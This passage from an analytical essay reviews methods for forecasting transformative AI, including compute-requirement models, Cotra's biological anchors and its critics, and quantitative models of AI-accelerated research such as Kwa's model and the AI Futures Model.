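Extrapolating a constant doubling time assumes that money, chips and researchers will keep growing quickly, as they did during the period that produced the trend. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for another year, and then a shortage of chips or investment stretches the doubling time to eight months. Going from 16 hours to a work-year would take 44 months in total, instead of 28. Forecasters could not predict this delay from the trend line alone, because the data would look the same until the shortage began.

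Davidson's method handles inputs better, because growth in research or computing power changes the number of trials. But the chance per trial stays fixed, so the method leaves out AI that improves the research itself. Such feedback would shorten successive doublings of the time horizon. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon would reach a work-year in 21 months. After three doublings, this path would be only about a month ahead of a trend with constant four-month doublings, too little to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's.

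Even when a trend has clearly changed, the record doesn't show how long the new trend will last. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months. But according to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during its eleven weeks at the company.

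## Comparing the computing power needed with the computing power available

Another family of models estimates when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI. A forecaster puts a probability distribution on the computing power that human-level AI requires, then forecasts how much the best-funded project will have each year. Comparing the two gives the probability that the project will have enough by a given year.

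In an invented example, a forecaster thinks that training human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ operations, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. She therefore gives the logarithm of the requirement a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 2. The largest training run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the figure grows tenfold a year, so its logarithm after t years is 26.7 + t. The chance that the supply is sufficient by then is

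P(t) = Φ((26.7 + t − 30) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A colleague has the same central estimate but a standard deviation of 4.

| Years from now | Supply | Chance it is enough (spread of 2 powers of ten) | Chance it is enough (spread of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 12.5% | 28% |
| 3.3 | 10³⁰ | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 × 10³¹ | 80% | 66% |
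| 10 | 5 × 10³⁶ | over 99% | 95% |

The wider spread more than doubles the chance at one year but leaves the median at 3.3 years.

The top row gives some probability that today's computing power is already enough, but human-level AI doesn't exist yet. If the forecasters conclude that the requirement must be higher than today's supply, they have to remove that probability and rescale the rest. The chances of arrival in the coming year then become 8% and 10%, and the medians move to 3.4 and 4.3 years. They could also keep the probability, because the hardware may be sufficient while the right program is missing. In that case, the curve shows when enough computing power will be available, which may be before human-level AI arrives.

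### How The Uncertain Future worked

Developers at the Singularity Institute wrote most of The Uncertain Future in the summer of 2008 and released it in December 2009, according to the notes that accompany the code, the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*. They applied the method to "neuromorphic" AI, a simulation of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence. Users entered their beliefs about:

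- whether human-level AI is possible in principle
- the year in which Moore's law will stop
- the computing power that a brain simulation requires
- the money available to the best-funded project
- the year in which neuroscientists will know enough to build the simulation
- the year in which AI of any other design will arrive
- nuclear war and other disasters that would halt science
- how much research would speed up if people raised human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos over several generations

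Users gave the first answer as a single probability and most of the others as curves they shaped on the screen. Rayhawk and colleagues put experts' views beside the entry boxes so that someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk, for example, could defer to people who did. For the brain's computing power, users could load a curve based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, centred on about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or one based on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴. These centres are 16 doublings apart, so if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, choosing one expert over the other moves the date by 32 years.

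*A5 Math*, one of the application's help pages, sets out the test for whether there is enough hardware. *A5 Math* compares two quantities:

computing power per dollar × dollars available > computing power required

Users entered the budget and the computing requirement as log-normal distributions. Dividing one log-normal quantity by another gives a log-normal result, so the computing power needed per dollar is also log-normal. Suppose the requirement is 10¹⁷ operations per second with a spread of 2 powers of ten, and the budget is $100 million with a spread of 1 power of ten. The project then needs 10⁹ operations per second for each dollar, with a spread of √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 powers of ten. The application compared this threshold with a forecast in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially and then levels off.

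Having enough hardware was only one of three conditions for neuromorphic AI. If a user gave a 90% chance that AI is possible, a 50% chance of enough hardware by 2040 and a 40% chance of enough neuroscience by then, the application multiplied these to get an 18% chance of neuromorphic AI by 2040. It combined this with the user's curve for other kinds of AI. It modeled intelligence enhancement by speeding up the timeline of research progress, so if research doubled in speed in 2040, the progress a user had expected by 2060 would come by 2050.

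The mathematical framework was a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of variables in which the chance that one of them changes at any moment depends on the current state of the variables that influence it. Rayhawk and colleagues fixed the network's structure and let users set the numbers. The last graph showed the chance that AI or a catastrophe had ended business as usual by each year, which *A10 Math* gives as

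P(AI or catastrophe) = P(AI) + P(catastrophe) − P(AI) × P(catastrophe)

With a 50% chance of AI and a 40% chance of catastrophe, the result is 70%. The final term treats the two as independent, which seems inconsistent with the preceding step, where the chance of AI was already lowered to allow for catastrophes that stop research. If each simulated history ends at whichever event comes first, the two can't both happen, and the answer should be 90%.

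The developers of The Uncertain Future acknowledged in its FAQ that users' beliefs about the inputs are not independent either. If a simulation has to copy every neuron, for example, it will need both more computing power and more neuroscience. Suppose hardware and neuroscience each have a 10% chance of being ready by some early date. The chance that both are ready is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always advance together. Now suppose neuromorphic AI and other AI each have a 30% chance of not arriving by 2070. The chance that neither arrives is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they always fail together. A common cause, such as the general pace of science, can therefore make both very early arrival and long stagnation more likely.

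The application also gave users no way to account for model uncertainty. They could change the parameters but not the structure, which the developers had simplified to keep the calculations manageable. Suppose the application gave someone a 99% chance of AI by 2070, but she thought there was a 20% chance that its structure was badly wrong, in which case she would put the chance of AI at 50%. She would have to calculate her overall probability herself, as 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%. The tool didn't last long because it needed Java in the browser, which a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Uncertain Future* described as effectively dead by 2013.

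### Running a brain and training one

People had compared brains with computers well before 2008. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, and in 1999 he changed his date for human-level AI to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

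All three looked at how many operations the brain performs per second, which bears on the computing power needed to run an AI system. Training one takes far more. In the earlier example of a training run, 10,000 chips at 40% of peak speed performed 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, near the top of Kurzweil's range, those chips could run 4,000 brains at once, so hardware is no longer the obstacle to running one. An Open Philanthropy report on the brain's computing power makes this distinction between running and training. A colleague's study of when people could afford to train such systems used the report's estimates as an input.

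### Cotra's biological anchors

That colleague was Ajeya Cotra, who circulated a draft report on "biological anchors" in 2020. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she described in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system using the methods and knowledge of 2020. As Epoch AI explains, she could find no single obvious answer in biology, so she used six:

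- **Lifetime.** Training takes as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is 10²⁴.
- **Neural network, in short, medium and long versions.** The system is a neural network that runs at about the speed of the brain, and results from existing networks indicate how much data it needs.
- **Genome.** The system also runs at about the speed of the brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Its training resembles evolution.
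- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations.

The three neural network anchors differ in their "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a moment is enough. For running a company, it might take years. The cost of training is roughly

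operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

A commenter on Cotra's later update gave her median for the number of data points as 22 trillion. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this simplified formula gives 2 × 10²⁸ operations if each data point lasts a second, 2 × 10³³ if it lasts a day and 7 × 10³⁵ if it lasts a year. Cotra used broad distributions for each version, but the horizon still greatly affected the estimate.

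She gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium horizon, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. She reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, which left 25% for the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors.

On the supply side, she started from training runs of about 10²³ operations, the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. She then projected how much companies would be willing to spend, how fast the price of computing would fall and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050.

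In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, progress had been surprisingly fast, and training on short horizons looked more promising. Later results support the last reason. Companies train language models mainly to predict the next fragment of text, which is a very short horizon, and then use reinforcement learning on longer tasks. The best of these models can now complete many tasks that take people hours.

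Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised problems that the revision did not settle. One pointed out that, by one estimate, the public supply of text was about 3.2 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the 22 trillion data points. Another noted that Cotra had not modelled events that halt research, so a law that delayed AI by 20 years would make her dates look badly wrong. Her forecast was conditional on no such events occurring, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts are now.

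### The growth rate that was too low

Most forecasters now expect transformative AI well before 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, doubling every two and a half years. Epoch AI's later data put the rise at 200% a year, or a tripling. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were fairly close.

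Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the target at about twelve powers of ten. A constant growth rate is cruder than Cotra's model, but it shows how much each correction matters:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute grows each year by | Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year | 8.3 times | 13 years |
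| Epoch AI's for all factors | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Algorithms account for nine of the ten years. By comparison, a hundredfold error in the computing requirement would have moved the date by less than four years at Cotra's rates. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist complained early on that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

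Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. By the end of that period, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match a famous network from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow benchmark and nobody could work directly on a system that didn't exist. Later research showed that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that image recognition was one of the easy ones.

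In 2022 a reader of her update asked whether she still believed the doubling time was two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten notes that she listed about five changes that shortened her forecast, and that none of them simply shortened this doubling time. Some critics suspect that a model with so many adjustable numbers will end up at a date its sponsors find respectable. The commenter concedes that the changes don't prove such a motive, but they do show that a modeller can move a date by ten years without correcting the most inaccurate input.

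A sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies each input to see which ones matter, might have revealed the error. Cotra discussed the important parameters and let readers change them, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought her forecast was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had allowed effective compute to grow anywhere from 3-fold to 11-fold a year, the wait in the table would have ranged from 25 years at the slowest rate to less than 12 at the fastest.

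### Whether the brain is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that correcting the inputs would not make the method work, and called forecasting AI from biology "the trick that never works". Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right, and supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the computation AI requires depends on how people build it, and that the brain works differently. He also expected that if existing approaches were going to take until 2050, researchers would find new ones well before then.

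In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defends Cotra's forecast, which he found the most informative one available. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but thinks the method can still set rough limits on the date. The evolution anchor looks like a natural upper limit, since evolution did produce human intelligence, but it counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that anyone repeating the process would also have to simulate the world in which the animals lived, which could take far more computation than simulating the simple environments in which today's AI systems train.

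Alexander replies that progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. More computing power has kept producing better models, and no new paradigm has displaced deep learning. When John Crox, another analyst, put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, he got a date of 2030. The corrected method's result therefore matches current forecasts, but those forecasts haven't yet been proved right.

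*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post, sides with Yudkowsky. Its author accepts that people can make good estimates by multiplying rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. But the author's own estimate of the number of American car dealerships was ten times too low, because several guesses erred in the same direction. A single guess with no connection to reality ruins the product. The author thinks the evolution anchor is such a guess, because over 90% of the computation in it comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose mental activity has little to do with how humans evolved.

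Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the middle one would barely change the result. This defends the median well but the rest of the distribution poorly, because the probabilities of very early and very late arrival come from the extreme anchors. In the invented example, the two forecasters agreed on the median, but their probabilities for the following year differed by a factor of more than two.

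The two also disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. Since 2024, companies have improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer, which takes extra computation when the model is in use. The LessWrong post counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to explain a twenty-year error.

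In December 2025 the AI Futures Project judged that the method has a surprisingly good record, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done better than their contemporaries would have. That is fair if they are compared with people who expected AI in centuries or never. But Moravec's first date passed without AI, his second is still in the future, and the late 2020s, when Kurzweil and Legg expected AI, aren't over. If AI does arrive on their schedule, it will partly be because two things they left out, the computing power needed for training and the improvement of algorithms, happened to offset each other. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but he didn't give a probability distribution over dates, which would have been harder to get right.

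### Requirements without brains

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, uses trends in language model performance to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI. As companies use more computation in training, models get better at predicting human text, and the gap between their predictions and the best possible ones shrinks predictably. The smaller the gap, the more text an ideal judge must read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If each token provides 0.001 units of evidence on a logarithmic scale and the judge wants odds of 9 to 1, the judge must read ln 9 / 0.001, or about 2,200 tokens. A model that could pass as human for the length of a scientific paper could presumably write one, so the computation needed to train such a model gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed for transformative AI.

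The limit can be very high. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how language models improve, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the computation used in training. Making the passage ten times as long requires a gap one-tenth the size, which takes 10^(1/0.15), or nearly 5 million, times as much computation. Real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones, which lowers the requirement. An AI system may also do useful research without writing like a person, and companies now train models to succeed at tasks as well as to imitate text. On the other hand, a model that can predict the words of a finished paper may still be unable to do the experiments.

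Most recent models estimate the computing power needed from tests of what AI systems can do. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. The AI Futures Project now compares the computing power needed with the supply, as Cotra did, and estimates the amount needed by extrapolating benchmarks such as METR's time horizon.

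As a rough calculation, suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Each doubling of the horizon then takes about 2.4 times as much effective compute. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a work-year takes seven doublings, or about 400 times today's effective compute. Cotra's anchors, by contrast, spanned more than sixteen powers of ten. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, it would reach the required level in 28 months, the same answer as extending the horizon trend by date. If growth slows to 3-fold a year, it would take five and a half years, a delay that extending the trend by date would miss.

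## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The calculations so far assume a growth rate for effective compute. But AI systems now do part of the research that makes algorithms more efficient, so better AI can raise that rate by speeding up the research, which then produces still better AI. Several groups have modelled this feedback loop to estimate how much sooner it would bring full automation and whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people.

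### Yudkowsky's call for formal models

Sandberg complained in 2010 that hardly anyone had modelled an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky responded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the quantity to model was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much smarter AI becomes when it uses its existing intelligence to improve itself.

His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. A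 feedback loop in AI research would also have a strength and a delay, although Yudkowsky did not claim that AI resembles uranium. The delay would arise because a company must train a new model before it can use it for research.

Yudkowsky described three positions on the strength of the loop. If each gain in ability requires exponentially more computing power, self-improvement fizzles out. If the returns resemble those human civilisation has had from science, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. If they are much larger, AI far surpasses people before anyone has time to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky leaned towards the last position, but he wanted every side to write its view as curves relating investment to results, say which historical facts would rule a curve out, and forecast from the remaining curves. He thought people probably cannot know the date of an intelligence explosion.

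*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number like k for AI research. The number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements compound when it exceeds 1. It can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. Forecasters therefore need to measure the parts of the feedback loop as well as the speed of progress.

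### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) gave the condition a simple form in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It asks whether doubling research effort yields more or less than a doubling of software efficiency. The reasoning starts from a standard model of invention by the economist Charles Jones:

A′ = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, A′ is its yearly increase, and R is research effort. λ measures how much it helps to add effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, each doubling of effort eventually yields r = λ/β doublings of efficiency.

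Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore grows in step with A, and A′ becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the growth equation from Sandberg's review with φ = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is above 1. If λ is 1 and efficiency first doubles in six months, the next doublings take:

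| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With r = 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. Physical limits would stop this growth earlier, so the size of the explosion depends on how far away those limits are. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Davidson says the estimates of these limits came from asking people for guesses and were especially speculative. The commenter agrees that the simulation should have used a much wider range, which would give more probability to very dramatic explosions.

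*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion driven by software alone is possible, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. The condition on r applies once AI does all the research, but a forecast also has to cover the years when AI does only some of it.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built a small model of those years in about 15 hours. His February 2026 note for METR sets it out in two equations:

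S′ = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E))

- S is software efficiency, which Kwa assumes is the same for training AI and running it, and S′ is its yearly increase.
- C is computing power, so CS is effective compute.
- L is the labour of human researchers.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ measure how much research output rises with labour and with computing power.
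- β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, as in Jones's model.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.
- v measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute.
- σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, which is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that it never delays the rest.

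The second equation is easier to use when written in terms of the odds of automation, f/(1−f). The natural logarithm of these odds (the log-odds) equals v × (ln(CS) − ln E), so it rises by the same amount every time effective compute grows by a given factor. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which raises its logarithm by ln 13, or 2.56. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, with a midpoint of 2.85, so the log-odds rise by 2.56/2.85, or 0.9, each year. They are −0.51 at 37.5%, the midpoint of his range for f in January 2026, and 4.60 at 99%. At this pace, the increase of 5.11 takes 5.11/0.9, or about 5.7 years, and f reaches 99% in autumn 2031.

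Kwa's simulation gives a later median, which the note puts at mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. The main reason is that effective compute doesn't keep growing 13-fold a year. Kwa assumes that the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth drops to 2-fold and keeps slowing. Working through both equations with every parameter at its midpoint gives roughly this path:

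| Start of year | Share of tasks automated | People per remaining task, compared with no automation | Yearly growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6 times | 13-fold |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3 times | 11-fold |
| 2030 | 94% | 16 times | 6.5-fold |
| 2032 | 98% | 54 times | 5.3-fold |
| 2033 | 99% | 96 times | 5-fold |

The slower growth of staff and chips accounts for about a year of the delay from autumn 2031, and diminishing returns to software research account for a few months. The simulation draws each parameter from a range instead of using the midpoint, and its median date is a little earlier than the date the midpoints give.

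The feedback in this model is weak. Between 2026 and 2033, automation puts 60 times as many people on each remaining task, but because α is only about 0.21, this raises research output by a factor of 60^0.21, or 2.4, while growth in computing power raises it almost 50-fold. When nearly everything is automated, better software feeds back into research with a strength of αv, which is 0.07 at the midpoints, compared with 0.65 for β. Even at the most favourable ends of Kwa's ranges, αv is 0.23, still below β at 0.3, so no run of his model can produce self-sustaining acceleration.

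Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative, including that AI never quite automates everything. He wanted to see whether existing trends would lead to extremely powerful AI without a fast takeoff, and in his model they do. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

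That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He calls his values for β and v, the two parameters that matter most, educated guesses. In his sensitivity analysis, neither high diminishing returns nor slow automation alone would usually push the median past 2036, but the two together would. He also thinks nobody can test the model properly on earlier years, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

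### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's. It mainly estimates how well AI can automate and speed up software research, which it simulates in three stages.

**Coding.** The model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length the user thinks an Automated Coder needs. It extrapolates over effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the Automated Coder's arrival, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

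**Research taste** is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. It goes faster if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, and slower if a shortage of computing power for experiments holds up the automated coders.

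**Intelligence explosion.** In this stage, AI improves itself without human help. The model covers its progress to superintelligence and then to the limits of intelligence. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Taste matters in the last stage because faster coding is of little use to a laboratory that lacks the computing power to run its experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's version of the model estimates whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration, using the gap between top and median researchers, the speed at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the median case it could not, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got shorter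 in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each took less than 70% as long as the one before, and 70% is about the pace for r = 2 in the table above.

A takeoff can still be quick without such an explosion, because the model also includes growing computing power and some further gains from coding. In 26% of simulations, superintelligence arrived within a year of the Automated Coder, and in 43% within three years. Lifland raised both figures in his own forecast because the model omits automated chip research and production.

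The evidence about taste is thin, and the group estimated how quickly AI's taste will improve from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. There is little reason to be confident that choosing experiments will follow the same pattern. Kokotajlo calls the group's model the best available of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less about takeoff than about timelines. He also doubts its result that an early Automated Coder tends to mean a fast takeoff. If coding automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

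### One parameter, twenty-one years

Kwa's main complaint is about the doubling difficulty growth factor, a parameter for how much effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the time horizon requires compared with the previous one. If the factor is 1, the requirement stays the same. If it is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, so growth is superexponential and the horizon reaches infinity in finite time. Kwa reports that changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

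A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose the horizon must grow from 16 hours to 100 work-years, which takes 13.6 doublings, and the next doubling takes four months. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the parameter has this effect:

| Difficulty of each doubling compared with the last | Time to 100 work-years |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 4.5 years |
| 1.1 | 8.9 years |

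In the full model, the growth of chips and staff also slows, which further delays any path that has not reached the target before the slowdown. Kokotajlo found that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one, while keeping his other settings, delayed the arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

Lifland assigns a 90% probability to superexponential growth in AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview released in August 2026, he argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at practically every task of any length, so its time horizon will become infinite, which is impossible with a constant doubling time. He also thinks an AI needs many new skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks.

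His argument gives good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when. Lifland admits that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and counts this among the biggest limitations of using time horizons. He set it mainly by estimating how much harder one jump in task length would be than another, without first checking what his estimates implied for the forecast. He gave some weight to past data, but his belief that the horizon will become infinite hardly depends on those data.

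### titotal's critique

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth in the same curve, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The main objection was that the choice of curve largely determined the answer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, wherever it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The superexponential curve would then take 27 months to reach a horizon of one work-year from one hour, and 36 months from one second. Starting with AI that is 3,600 times less capable by this measure would therefore delay the forecast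 by only nine months, compared with almost four years on an exponential curve. titotal also objected that the model's curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly and that a graph the group had circulated showed a different curve.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors in the model, but he continued to defend superexponential growth and has since raised his probability of it from 45% to 90%. Titotal was right that current measurements did little to support the 2027 date, but did not refute the argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite.

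The December model replaced the old one and changed much more than the curve. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the milestone for superhuman coding moved back by about five years. According to the AI Futures Project, the delay had four causes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
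| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

Part of the largest change came from fixing a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, the group had unknowingly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. In Jones's equation, a single doubling of effort speeds up growth only for a time, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The group also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's contribution between the present and the coding milestone.

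### Chips and the wider economy

Two other models, Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), include more of the feedback outside software. Both base their estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI on Cotra's method. They then divide research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do them all.

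Suppose this gap is four powers of ten. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, AI crosses it in 3.6 years. If AI's help raises the yearly gain in algorithms from 5-fold to 25-fold while computing power still grows 2.6-fold, AI crosses it in 2.2 years. Davidson's model includes research on hardware as well as software, so AI can also speed up the design of the chips it runs on. GATE adds the wider economy, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model leave out this loop.

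Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted human-level AI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Both models continue past full automation, but according to the AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model that period well.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

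*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current strength of the software loop by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the rise in research effort that better AI produces, and the rise in AI capability that better algorithms produce. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power.

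The return to research is the same r that Davidson and Houlden used. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives an estimate of it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Using the uplift that engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised research effort by about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

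That gives the loop a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A loop of this strength can still speed up progress considerably, because each improvement leads to a further, smaller one. If staff and experiments keep growing at a steady rate, algorithms will in the long run improve 1/(1−0.585), or 2.4, times as fast as they would without the loop. A loop well below the threshold is therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

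The 15% threshold depends on rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, rather than 3-fold, when all improvements are counted. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. However, research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

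The 9% is uncertain too, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Surveys of Anthropic's staff show a rise from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. If the index rose at 14 points a year, that is about 14% per point, just short of the threshold, though such surveys are weak evidence. In a July note, METR (2026) reports that two of the paper's authors regard its calculation as a very loose first draft and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the link from AI capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

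Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests that this link is weaker than forecasters assume. In Kwa's model, a gap between benchmark results and real work would mean a lower starting share of automation. Lowering that share from 37.5% to 10% adds 1.9 years to the hand calculation. If the gap is widening, as Naam thinks, v is lower too. With a 10% start and Kwa's lowest value for v, reaching 99% automation would take 11 years, even if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is too weak to justify adopting the 11-year estimate, but it is a reason to extend the late tail of the forecast.

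### Growth spurts and fixed chips

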